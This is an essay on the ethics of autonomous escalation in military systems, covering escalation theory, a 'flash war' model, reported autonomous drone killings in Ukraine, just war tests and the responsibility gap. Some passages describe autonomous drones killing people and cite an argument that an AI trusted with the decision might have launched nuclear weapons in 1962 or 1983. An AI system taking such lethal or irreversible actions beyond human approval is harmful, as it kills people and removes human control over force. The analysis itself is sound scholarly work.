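# Ethical limits on autonomous escalation in military systems

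## How autonomous systems can escalate a conflict

Autonomous escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of an armed conflict that a machine causes, or helps to cause, without any responsible person having chosen it. Military strategists have studied how small conflicts grow into large ones since the early Cold War, and ethicists and lawyers ask who may decide to use force and on what grounds. Armed forces now use software to recognise targets, steer weapons, return fire and recommend strikes, and much of it works faster than the people responsible for it can follow. Orders, technical restrictions, requirements for human approval and agreements between rivals can limit such systems. Judging whether these limits are adequate requires an understanding of how the systems can escalate a conflict.

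### Where the machine acts

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In a loose sense, such weapons are old. In AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations gave the example of the anti-personnel mine, which explodes when someone steps on it. Newer weapons move, search and pick targets that no one specified beforehand. They can widen a war by hitting something their owners would have spared, such as a neutral ship or a radar that serves a rival's nuclear forces.

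In automated self-defence, commanders set a system to respond to an attack, or a suspected attack, without a further human decision. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because a crew would have only seconds to react. Ukrainian developers are working towards interceptor drones with similar autonomy, for use against Russia's long-range attack drones, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Shooting down a missile does little to escalate a conflict. The risk is greater when a system responds to an attack that is only suspected, or when it also fires on the ship or battery that launched the missile.

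A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Although it fires no weapons itself, it can escalate a conflict by changing what that human sees, such as which targets appear on a list or how likely an attack looks. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who pointed to the growing use of AI in generating targets, told AFP that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds around the clock. Many officers can review targets in parallel, so this figure indicates the volume of targets rather than the time any one officer had to review them.

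Military writers classify arrangements for human control by the person's place in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop attacks but need not approve them. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. These labels describe formal roles, which can differ from the control a person has in practice. A supervisor on the loop has too little time to stop an engagement that lasts two seconds. An operator in the loop can add very little if prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

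### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, and the political scientist James Johnson also adopts it in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021). Because only one side has to regard the rise as significant, a state can escalate a conflict by crossing a line it didn't know existed. Johnson therefore treats escalation as a matter of perception first and firepower second.

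Vertical escalation makes the fighting more intense, through heavier weapons or more valuable targets. Horizontal escalation widens it to new places, participants or domains such as cyberspace. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a strike but called it off less than an hour before it was due, and US forces instead used cyberattacks against Iranian radar and missile batteries. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, interprets this as choosing horizontal escalation over vertical. Both kinds tend to lead to further escalation because, as HCSS's *Back to the Brink* puts it, not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has started.

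Escalation can also be classified by intention. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage, show resolve or avoid defeat. In inadvertent escalation, someone acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Accidental escalation results from something no responsible person intended, such as a malfunction. Suppose a patrol drone fires on a rival's coastguard vessel. The rival sees the same attack whatever the reason for it. If a minister ordered the attack to frighten the rival, the escalation is deliberate. If a commander had cleared the drone to fire on any boat that came within five kilometres, thinking the rival would accept this as ordinary self-protection, it is inadvertent. If the software mistook a mast for a missile tube, it is accidental.

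Johnson warns that these categories overlap and adds another, catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two rivals against each other, for example through a cyberattack that the victim blames on its main enemy.

The best-known model of escalation is the 1965 ladder of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. It has 44 rungs, from manoeuvring below the level of a crisis up to what he called "spasm or insensate war". An earlier version had 16, including a show of force, a limited evacuation and a controlled local war. Firebreaks, which are thresholds that states recognise and hesitate to cross, separate groups of rungs. The most important is the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. The ladder simplifies how states behave, since they skip rungs, climb back down, and may disagree about which rung they are on. Johnson expects AI to worsen that disagreement by adding rungs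 whose place on the ladder rivals have never agreed on.

Richard Smoke, another Cold War theorist, emphasized salient limits, which are boundaries that both sides understand and respect, whether or not they are written down. A programmer can encode a border more easily than an unspoken understanding that nobody shoots at crewed aircraft, because somebody has to notice and state the understanding first.

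### From an error to a wider war

The simplest way an autonomous system can escalate a conflict is by misclassifying an object. A sensor detects the object, software assigns it to a class, and a weapon or crew acts on that classification. Because real attacks are rare, classification errors are more dangerous than the system's accuracy figure suggests. If a warning system examined 10,000 radar tracks, one of them hostile, and wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless tracks, it would raise about ten false alarms for the one real attack, despite being right about 99.9 per cent of harmless tracks.

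On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them, so The Forge is not quite right to attribute the misidentification to Aegis. The error arose as people read the system under stress, and many future errors will probably arise the same way. A grave error gives the other side a reason to escalate, though governments sometimes choose not to. Iranian leaders took the shooting for a deliberate attack, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to fight the United States, but the war did not widen, and Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution about two weeks later.

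Speed removes the chance to catch an error before it does harm. Johnson argues that having less time to decide leaves leaders with fewer ways to de-escalate. Armed forces have strong reasons to accept that risk. "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making," Danylo Tsvok, who leads Ukraine's Defense Artificial Intelligence Center, told the Associated Press in an interview published by NDTV as *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. If one side automates its responses, the other must automate too or accept being slower. Jamming also encourages automation, since a drone that loses its radio link must either abandon its mission or continue without an operator.

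When both sides use autonomous systems, an error by one system can trigger an attack by the other. For example, a drone turns sharply, and the rival's air defence battery classes the turn as an attack run and switches on its targeting radar. The drone's software classes the radar as a threat and attacks it, and the battery fires back. Both systems have followed their instructions, but they were never tested together because neither side would share its code with the other.

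Misread signals can also escalate a conflict, though more slowly. States in a crisis move ships to show resolve and hold fire to show restraint, and these gestures work only if the rival believes they were intended. When a machine acts, the rival has to guess whether it was following orders or malfunctioning. Existing drones offer some evidence of how governments interpret machines' actions, though people controlled or directed most of them. In February 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and struck the airbase that had launched it, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel then hit air defences near Damascus before Russian intervention calmed the situation. The Forge essay argues that Iran probably would not have risked a crewed aircraft on such a mission, and attributes this to moral hazard, in which people take greater risks when they do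 not bear the consequences. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames and surveys, which the essay also describes, suggest that drones can limit escalation, since the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Both findings can be true, because leaders may take greater risks with drones and still face milder retaliation until a pilot comes under fire.

Johnson is most concerned about a misreading at the nuclear threshold. He asks how AI affects the political scientist Barry Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, in which measures that a state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe; the fog of war; and offensive military doctrine. Suppose one side attacks its rival's command networks to win a conventional battle. If the rival also controls its nuclear forces through those networks, it may mistake the attack for the start of a disarming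 strike and feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. The prospect of AI finding submarines and mobile launchers sharpens this fear, whether or not AI can do so, because the threatened side acts on what it believes. Johnson allows that AI could also help, for example by cutting false alarms in early-warning systems. The steps in his argument are plausible, but he does not measure how often the whole sequence would occur.

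### The flash crash and the "flash war"

The best-documented example of automated systems driving one another comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down on the day, fell a further five or six per cent within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. In a joint report, the US securities and futures regulators said that one fund's automated program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, played a central part. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Economists have since disputed how much the program contributed to the fall.

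A "flash war" would be the military equivalent of a flash crash in financial markets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) makes this comparison and argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, which makes rapid, software-driven escalation more likely.

The market analogy describes the feedback loop well but little else about war. The futures exchange could halt all the traders at once, but no body has that power over two armies. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which is impossible with a missile strike. Falling prices also attract bargain-hunters, who help stop the fall, whereas casualties tend to produce demands for more force. But the analogy also makes war look faster than it is, because missiles take time to fly and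 ammunition runs out. A cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour needs twenty minutes to cover 300 kilometres, which leaves time for a telephone call before it lands.

Suppose that nothing slows the loop and each side answers the last act at *r* times its intensity. After *n* exchanges, the intensity is *r*ⁿ times that of the first act. If *r* is 1.2, so that each side hits back slightly harder, twenty exchanges multiply the intensity by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If *r* is 0.9, the intensity falls to 0.9²⁰, or about an eighth, of its starting level. Two systems can escalate at the 1.2 rate without anyone choosing it, if both have orders to reply in kind but their sensors overestimate every incoming blow by a fifth.

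One side can sometimes stop the escalation alone. If one side answers each attack with 1.2 times its intensity and the other answers with 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the intensity by 0.96, and the fight slowly dies down. Against an opponent who answers at 1.2, a side has to answer below about 0.83 for the intensity to fall.

At two seconds per exchange, which is plausible for jamming, cyber operations or drones already within range of one another, the thirty-eightfold rise over twenty exchanges takes forty seconds. A five-minute human review spans 150 exchanges. If the first act was a single shot, the formula gives more than a thousand shots at the 38th exchange, 76 seconds in, and some 750 billion by the end of the review. The last number could not be reached in practice, because something else, most likely empty magazines, would have ended the exchange long before then.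 If one side's system must instead wait for a five-minute review before each of its answers, the same twenty exchanges take about fifty minutes. The delay does not itself lower *r*, but it gives people time to do so.

This model leaves out people, who sceptics think are the part that matters. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two crisis games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players ran a fictional "Green State" against a nuclear-armed rival whose moves the organisers had fixed in advance. Only one group of players received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The two groups' first-round responses showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, instead of relying on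 force alone. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory.

That goes further than the games support. With 29 players, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, and it varied what people knew about a rival's AI without putting a machine in charge of any response. The result is somewhat reassuring about leaders who deliberate with the help of software, but it offers almost no reassurance about two automatic systems in contact, and a RAND wargame with autonomous forces did produce inadvertent escalation. Historical evidence supports the sceptics better. Truly inadvertent wars are rare, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. But forces in past conflicts generally had to wait for that authorisation.

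### Autonomy in the field by late 2026

Most of the public evidence about autonomous attack comes from Ukraine, and it has changed quickly. Neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In September 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still described a battlefield full of such weapons as being in the future, though plausibly only a few years away. AFP wrote that November that they were not yet in widespread use, although two reports of killings go further.

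On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* published a report that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The report relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around the middle of 2024. He said that in "Terminator mode" the drones cut their communications link, searched an area with onboard AI and struck what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says the drones killed at least two combatants. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one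 man in the drone business speaking two years after the event, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account.

The second report is stronger. On 24 August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a Russian Molniya drone had killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both repeat the *Times* account and do not independently confirm it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer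 in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could view its stored terrain images and code for recognising kinds of target. *Times* reporters photographed the computers from two wrecks, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. The technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

The term "fully autonomous" also needs care here, because operators apparently chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, leaving it to pick only its final target, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On that account, a human was out of the loop after launch, but the drone did not select the three people it killed. Neither reported attack widened the war, as far as the published accounts show. Both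 happened during a full-scale invasion, when one more strike crosses few thresholds. Sending the same drone over a border in peacetime would cross more.

Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) describes a case outside Zaporizhzhia. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, told the Ukrainian outlet DOU that Russia had used another AI-driven drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts who examined V2Us found no components for operator control. The analysts also say the drones select targets independently and coordinate in groups by visual markings.

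Ukraine's position is less clear. Officially, it fields no system that can select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing, in Russian-annexed Crimea, AI that selects targets independently, Meduza reported. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests. Tsvok told AP that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, Kakissis (2026) reported for NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Beskrestnov expects Russia's long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets with AI as well, because jamming makes satellite navigation useless over both countries.

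## Moral tests for force that may widen a conflict

A drone strike that could start a war is harder to justify than one that kills as many people in a war already under way. Most philosophers comparing such acts draw on the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of argument about when and how much force people may use. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, places this tradition between pacifism and the view that war has no moral limits. The tradition's tests apply whether a person or a machine carries out the act, so a commander who lets software return fire needs the same justification as one who gives the order in person.

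### Going to war and fighting in it

Jus ad bellum is the set of principles on when a state may go to war. Suppose a rival's missile battery sinks a state's patrol ship, and the state considers going to war in response. Just cause requires a wrong grave enough to warrant war, and self-defence against an attack is the standard example. Legitimate authority requires that someone entitled to commit the country to war make the decision, which gives critics one reason to object when a machine makes it. Last resort rules out war while a reasonable peaceful remedy remains, such as compensation through a mediator. Proportionality requires that the likely harm of the whole war not outweigh the good of winning it. Reasonable prospect of success rules out a war that the state will probably lose, because people would die for nothing.

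According to Renic, the success test entered the tradition in the sixteenth century, and critics have challenged it by asking what should count as success and whether some hopeless struggles are worth fighting. A people facing extermination may have good reason to resist against terrible odds.

Jus in bello, the principles on how to fight, has a proportionality test that people easily confuse with the one for going to war. A commander applying it weighs the civilian harm expected from one attack against its military advantage, while a government deciding whether to go to war weighs the whole conflict, including the other side's likely response. Destroying an uncrewed radar in a desert harms no civilians and brings a clear advantage, so it passes the test for a single attack. But if the radar serves the rival's nuclear forces, the same attack could start a catastrophe and fail the wider test.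 A weapon that only estimates casualties near its target would miss this harm.

### Force short of war

Much of the force that states use falls short of war. The American philosopher Michael Walzer suggested separate principles for such measures, including no-fly zones and pinpoint strikes, and called them jus ad vim, the just use of force. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed these principles in 2013. They argued that a state has more just causes for limited force than for war. An attack on an embassy, for example, might warrant a raid but not an invasion. In return, the state must meet a further test, the probability of escalation. They use "escalation" more narrowly than usual, to mean the step from limited force to war. In *Syria and the Just Use of Force Short of War*, written for Ethics & International Affairs when President Obama was considering a strike over Syria's use of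 chemical weapons, they held that a high probability of escalation rules out limited strikes even where there is just cause.

Brunstetter developed the theory in a 2021 book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*. Reviewing the book in *But Is It Good Enough?*, the ethicist Christian Nikolaus Braun identifies two overarching maxims in it, a "presumption against escalation" and a "predisposition towards maximal restraint". The book's chapter *The Probability of Escalation Principle* justifies the presumption on the grounds that limited force differs in kind from war only because it avoids war's scale and unpredictability, and loses that moral advantage if it grows into war.

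A government must also decide which level of force to use, a step Brunstetter calls the "Rubicon assessment". In *Wading Knee-Deep into the Rubicon*, Brunstetter (2020) treats limited strikes as an alternative to war, not as part of the process of last resort. The failure of a limited strike therefore does not by itself justify a bigger one. A defence system that raised its level of force each time the previous level failed would breach this principle, even if every step looked modest.

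The philosopher Helen Frowe (2016) argues in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* that jus ad vim is unnecessary because the traditional principles of jus ad bellum, properly understood, already cover the same uses of force. Brunstetter (2016) replied in *Jus ad Vim* that Frowe was relying on revisionist just war theory, which judges killing in war by individual rights and responsibilities, and that the moral rules are unclear in a grey area between law enforcement and war. Frowe answered that none of her criticisms depended on revisionism. She argued that the harms of escalation count in proportionality on any view, and that moral principles cover even uses of force that the law may neglect.

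Frowe is logically right that anyone who weighs a strike properly must already count the war it might start. She also holds that the tests for going to war apply throughout a conflict, so a commander who widens a war needs to meet them again. The case for a separate presumption against escalation is practical. Officials in a hurry tend to leave out remote harms, and a presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to escalate. But the presumption depends on a contested starting point. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* points out that Brunstetter puts a presumption against war at the heart of just war thinking. Someone who starts instead from a duty to stop injustice may think it worse to hold back, for instance when limited strikes have failed to end a massacre.

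Other critics fear that a theory with more just causes will lead to more force. Braun finds arguably the most powerful critique of limited force in *Humane*, by the historian Samuel Moyn, although Moyn does not discuss jus ad vim directly. Moyn argues that careful, limited force is "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space". His main example is the US drone campaign under Obama, who required near-certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. Moyn thinks this rule helped quiet objections to the war itself. Brunstetter agrees with much of this criticism and designed his restraints partly in response to Obama's strikes. Braun tries to reconcile the two views by accepting limited force while urging states to invest in mediation and reconstruction, so that they need it less often.

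The escalation test does not address Moyn's concern about endless war. Strikes on people who cannot hit back have almost no chance of starting a larger war, so a state could carry them out every week for twenty years and pass the test each time. Uncrewed aircraft make such a campaign easier to sustain because they place so little burden on the public at home.

### A strike that may start a war

Suppose a state can destroy a drone base whose next attack would kill 50 people. The strike would kill five people and might start a war that would kill 20,000. Without a war, the strike would save 45 lives on balance. If *p* is the probability that it starts the war, the expected deaths from war are 20,000 × *p*. The strike would be expected to kill more people than it saves if that figure exceeded 45, which happens when *p* exceeds 45 ÷ 20,000, or 0.225 per cent (about one in 444). If the war would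 kill 200,000, the limit falls to about one in 4,444.

Holding back may also carry a risk of war, in which case only the risk that the strike adds counts. If the chance of war is 3 per cent without the strike and 3.2 per cent with it, the strike adds 40 expected deaths and just passes. It would fail at 3.3 per cent, because it would then add 60.

Nobody can measure differences this small from experience. If a state had carried out *n* similar strikes and none had led to war, it could be 95 per cent confident that the risk per strike was below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the risk was below the limit of 0.225 per cent, it would need more than 1,300 such strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 36 limited US military operations between 1991 and mid-2009. Even if none had led to war, they would show only that the risk was below about 8 per cent, some 35 times the limit. The same calculation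 for the more than 330 US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2012 gives about 0.9 per cent. But Pakistan's government tacitly accepted those strikes, and a hostile power would not.

An analyst could instead multiply several guesses. Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking the strike for the start of an invasion, a 20 per cent chance of then hitting back hard, and a 10 per cent chance of fighting on until the conflict becomes a war. The risk of war is then 0.2 per cent, and the strike passes the test. If the guesses are 11, 22 and 11 per cent, the risk is 0.27 per cent and the strike fails, yet no intelligence service can tell a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding from an 11 per cent one. The calculation is more useful for ruling strikes out. If the risk of war is anywhere near 5 per cent, as it might be for an attack close to nuclear forces, the expected deaths are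 about 1,000, which is too many for the exact figure to matter much.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, would use the best available estimate of the risk, however rough. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.05 per cent or 1 per cent, the average is 0.525 per cent, the expected deaths from war are 105, and the strike is wrong on this view. A consequentialist must still choose despite the uncertainty, because declining to strike also carries expected deaths.

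A rights theorist would first ask who would die and what they have done. If the five are launching the drones, they may have lost their right not to be killed in defence of others. If they are bystanders, their deaths need a separate justification, and many rights theorists accept such deaths only as a side effect the attacker did not intend and tried to avoid. Most of the 20,000 would have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. But their deaths would also depend on the rival's decision to retaliate, and rights theorists disagree about how much responsibility that shifts to the rival.

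Some of them compare people's claims one at a time. If the war's victims would come at random from a population of 20 million, a strike at the 0.225 per cent limit exposes each person to a risk of about two in a million, while each of the 50 faces near-certain death without it. That comparison could permit the strike even if the risk of war were above the limit. Others reply that if war breaks out, 20,000 actual people will die, however small each one's risk was beforehand.

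A precautionary reasoner gives extra weight to irreversible catastrophes and expects anyone who would risk one to show that the risk is acceptable. Since no one can show that this risk is below 0.225 per cent, the state should hold back or reduce the danger, for example by warning the rival that no invasion will follow. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning rules out every option, since restraint can also end in war if the rival takes it for weakness. It works best where one option is plainly safer, as when waiting an hour does little harm.

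The consequentialist and precautionary views differ more when software applies the same rule many times. If a system approved strikes that each carried a 0.2 per cent risk of war, every strike would meet the consequentialist limit, but the chance of at least one war over 100 independent strikes would be about 18 per cent. A consequentialist might still accept the policy because the expected lives saved exceed the expected lives lost, but a precautionary reasoner would reject it.

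### Renic's case against prediction

Renic, a lecturer in military ethics at the University of New South Wales, argues that AI is more likely to distort than improve the answers to two just war tests, reasonable prospect of success and probability of escalation. He singles these out as the tests that look best suited to AI, because both concern odds, which conflict-forecasting software seems able to estimate. He also argues that relying on AI would damage the judgement of the people applying the tests.

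He accepts that humans have a dismal record of predicting how wars will go. Governments have always overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost, and in February 2022 Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) lists four biases that affect leaders' decisions: overconfidence; the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate time and cost; the illusion of validity, unwarranted faith in one's own predictions; and the prominence effect, in which one salient goal, such as security, crowds out the rest. McDermott is especially concerned about authoritarian leaders whom few institutions restrain.

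Renic thinks more data would not solve the problem because wars have no common scale of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and the odds differ for each. Analysts can count tanks and budgets but cannot quantify morale, will or luck. Escalation is similarly hard to predict because it depends on what a rival regards as significant, and the rival may not know that until the strike happens.

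An accurate forecast can also address the wrong question. Renic thinks a good enough AI would have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory in Libya in 2011, but would not have prompted anyone to ask what kind of peace would follow. The country collapsed after the victory. In Vietnam, American officials tracked enemy body counts but misjudged how long their opponents were willing to fight. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, describes a related danger, the "risk of predicted permissibility", in which software adds unwarranted certainty to a complex moral judgement and so makes a war look more permissible than it is.

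Renic's other concern is action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. For instance, goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive when they could stay still. He fears that working through a screen that keeps proposing actions will strengthen this tendency. He cites a report that users of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that marked people as targets, often spent only 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He concedes that the parallel with decisions to go to war is imperfect.

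He recommends that governments keep some slack in the process, meaning time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations, even when this is inefficient. He also recommends that they test for "suffocation points", where people lose meaningful human control, including the inclination to reason ethically and the ability to override the system. In Erskine's policy report, Renic suggests virtual-reality exercises that vary how fast people must decide, to see when their decisions get worse. His third recommendation is that leaders be realistic about war and stop treating its dilemmas as problems that the right algorithm will solve.

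Renic's argument about values holds however good the software becomes, because no dataset can establish what a just peace is or how much harm it would justify. His doubt about false precision also holds, since checking a forecast of 0.2 per cent would take more than a thousand similar cases. His objection that AI tends to produce false information will weaken as systems become more accurate. His claim about damaged judgement is plausible but has little direct evidence. The officials who trusted body counts in Vietnam did so without AI, and Lavender's users were choosing targets in a war that had already begun.

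### Machines as a check on panic

Renic's critics can point out that panic, rage and exhaustion also damage judgement, and that software has none of them. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler made a careful version of this case in a 2024 article, which they summarise in Erskine's report. They want leaders to practise "security dilemma sensibility", which means considering that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused it. AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts overlook. For example, a leader who sees a rival's missiles leaving their shelters may think only of an attack. Software could show that the rival moved them during its last three exercises, or that the movement began an hour after the leader's own forces went on alert.

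Holmes and Wheeler explore the idea through thought experiments on the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet Union. They see AI as a complement to human empathy, not a substitute for it. Trust often grows out of meetings between people, and Holmes and Wheeler warn that relying too heavily on AI could depersonalise diplomacy.

Others see more practical benefits. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, report the philosopher Karina Vold's suggestion that decision-support software could narrow down the possible courses of action, help commanders picture a situation and offset their fatigue.

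Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the same Cold War crises to argue that an AI trained on the doctrines of the time, and trusted with the decision, might have launched nuclear weapons in 1962 or in the false-alarm crisis of September 1983. Holmes and Wheeler would leave the decision to people, so this does not refute them. But an AI adviser trained on the same doctrines could still push leaders toward a launch, and automation bias would make its advice harder to resist.

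A lack of emotion also has drawbacks. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* notes, in its summary of Holmes and Wheeler's paper, that AI cannot experience fear or trust. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, fear of nuclear war helped push both leaders towards a compromise. Erskine and Miller add that states assume human restraint when they judge what a rival will do. That assumption may be wrong if a machine makes or shapes the decision.

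How much machine-generated advice helps will also depend on which leader receives it. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, suggests that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same advice very differently from leaders bound to a doctrine. The overconfident leaders who most need a second opinion may therefore be the least likely to use it well.

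The claim that machines can reduce error is strongest where someone can check the results. Engineers can count an early-warning system's false alarms and compare them with those of human crews. Nobody can do the same for judgements about a rival's fears, where Holmes and Wheeler offer thought experiments rather than trials. Their proposal does have an advantage over forecasting because it needs no exact probability. Before the strike on the drone base, software could list reasons the rival might mistake the strike for an invasion, and officials could then deal with each one, for instance by sending a warning or choosing another target. If officials had time to read the list, Renic's objections to prediction would be much weaker against this use.

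## Whether a machine may decide to kill

Some philosophers think an attack can pass every just war test and still be wrong because a machine decided on it. "Decided" here means only that software picked the target and the moment to fire, and that no person approved that particular attack. Several defenders of autonomous weapons deny that software decides anything in a fuller sense, and some of their replies to the objection depend on that denial.

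Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, had already raised the issue at the United Nations as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asks whether machines can target properly and, if they can, whether they should. The first question is partly about engineering, and its answer may change, but the second would remain open even if machines never made a mistake.

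### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. The term comes from *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. He assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. A manufacturer normally passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behavior. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

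One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The design need not be faulty, because a system that learns this way has to make errors. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to face the responsibility gap.

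The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned of the aircraft's limits and could not predict its choice. Nor is the commander, whose order did not determine what the aircraft did. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

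Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear the blame. He thinks it would be unfair for an army to blame the commander anyway. He does not apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which he likens to long-range artillery whose shells sometimes go astray.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers instead shows that a commander can be responsible for a drone's killings. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving weapons to someone who lacks the competence to use them is at least negligent, and negligent people are responsible for what follows. A commander who released a drone without good reason to trust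 it would be responsible for the same reason.

Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, disputed the premise about control in 2019, arguing that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm because they are in command of it. Suppose a drone would kill civilians if sent to a market and nobody if left in its crate. The order to send it determines whether civilians die, even if no one could predict which stall it would hit.

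Michael Robillard goes further, arguing in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the objection is incoherent because it requires a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. On his view, if the decisions are not the machine's own, they belong to the people who built and released it. Sparrow's child soldiers are a fair counterexample, since a ten-year-old makes real choices without being fully responsible for them. But the drones examined in Ukraine are not much like child soldiers, because they match camera images to kinds of target that people chose.

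An army could also make a rule about who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The chapter *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* distinguishes causing a harm, deserving moral blame for it and being responsible because of one's role. A navy could make each captain answerable for everything the ship's guns do, and a grieving family would then at least know who had to answer for the death. But the captain would not deserve blame for something no captain could have prevented.

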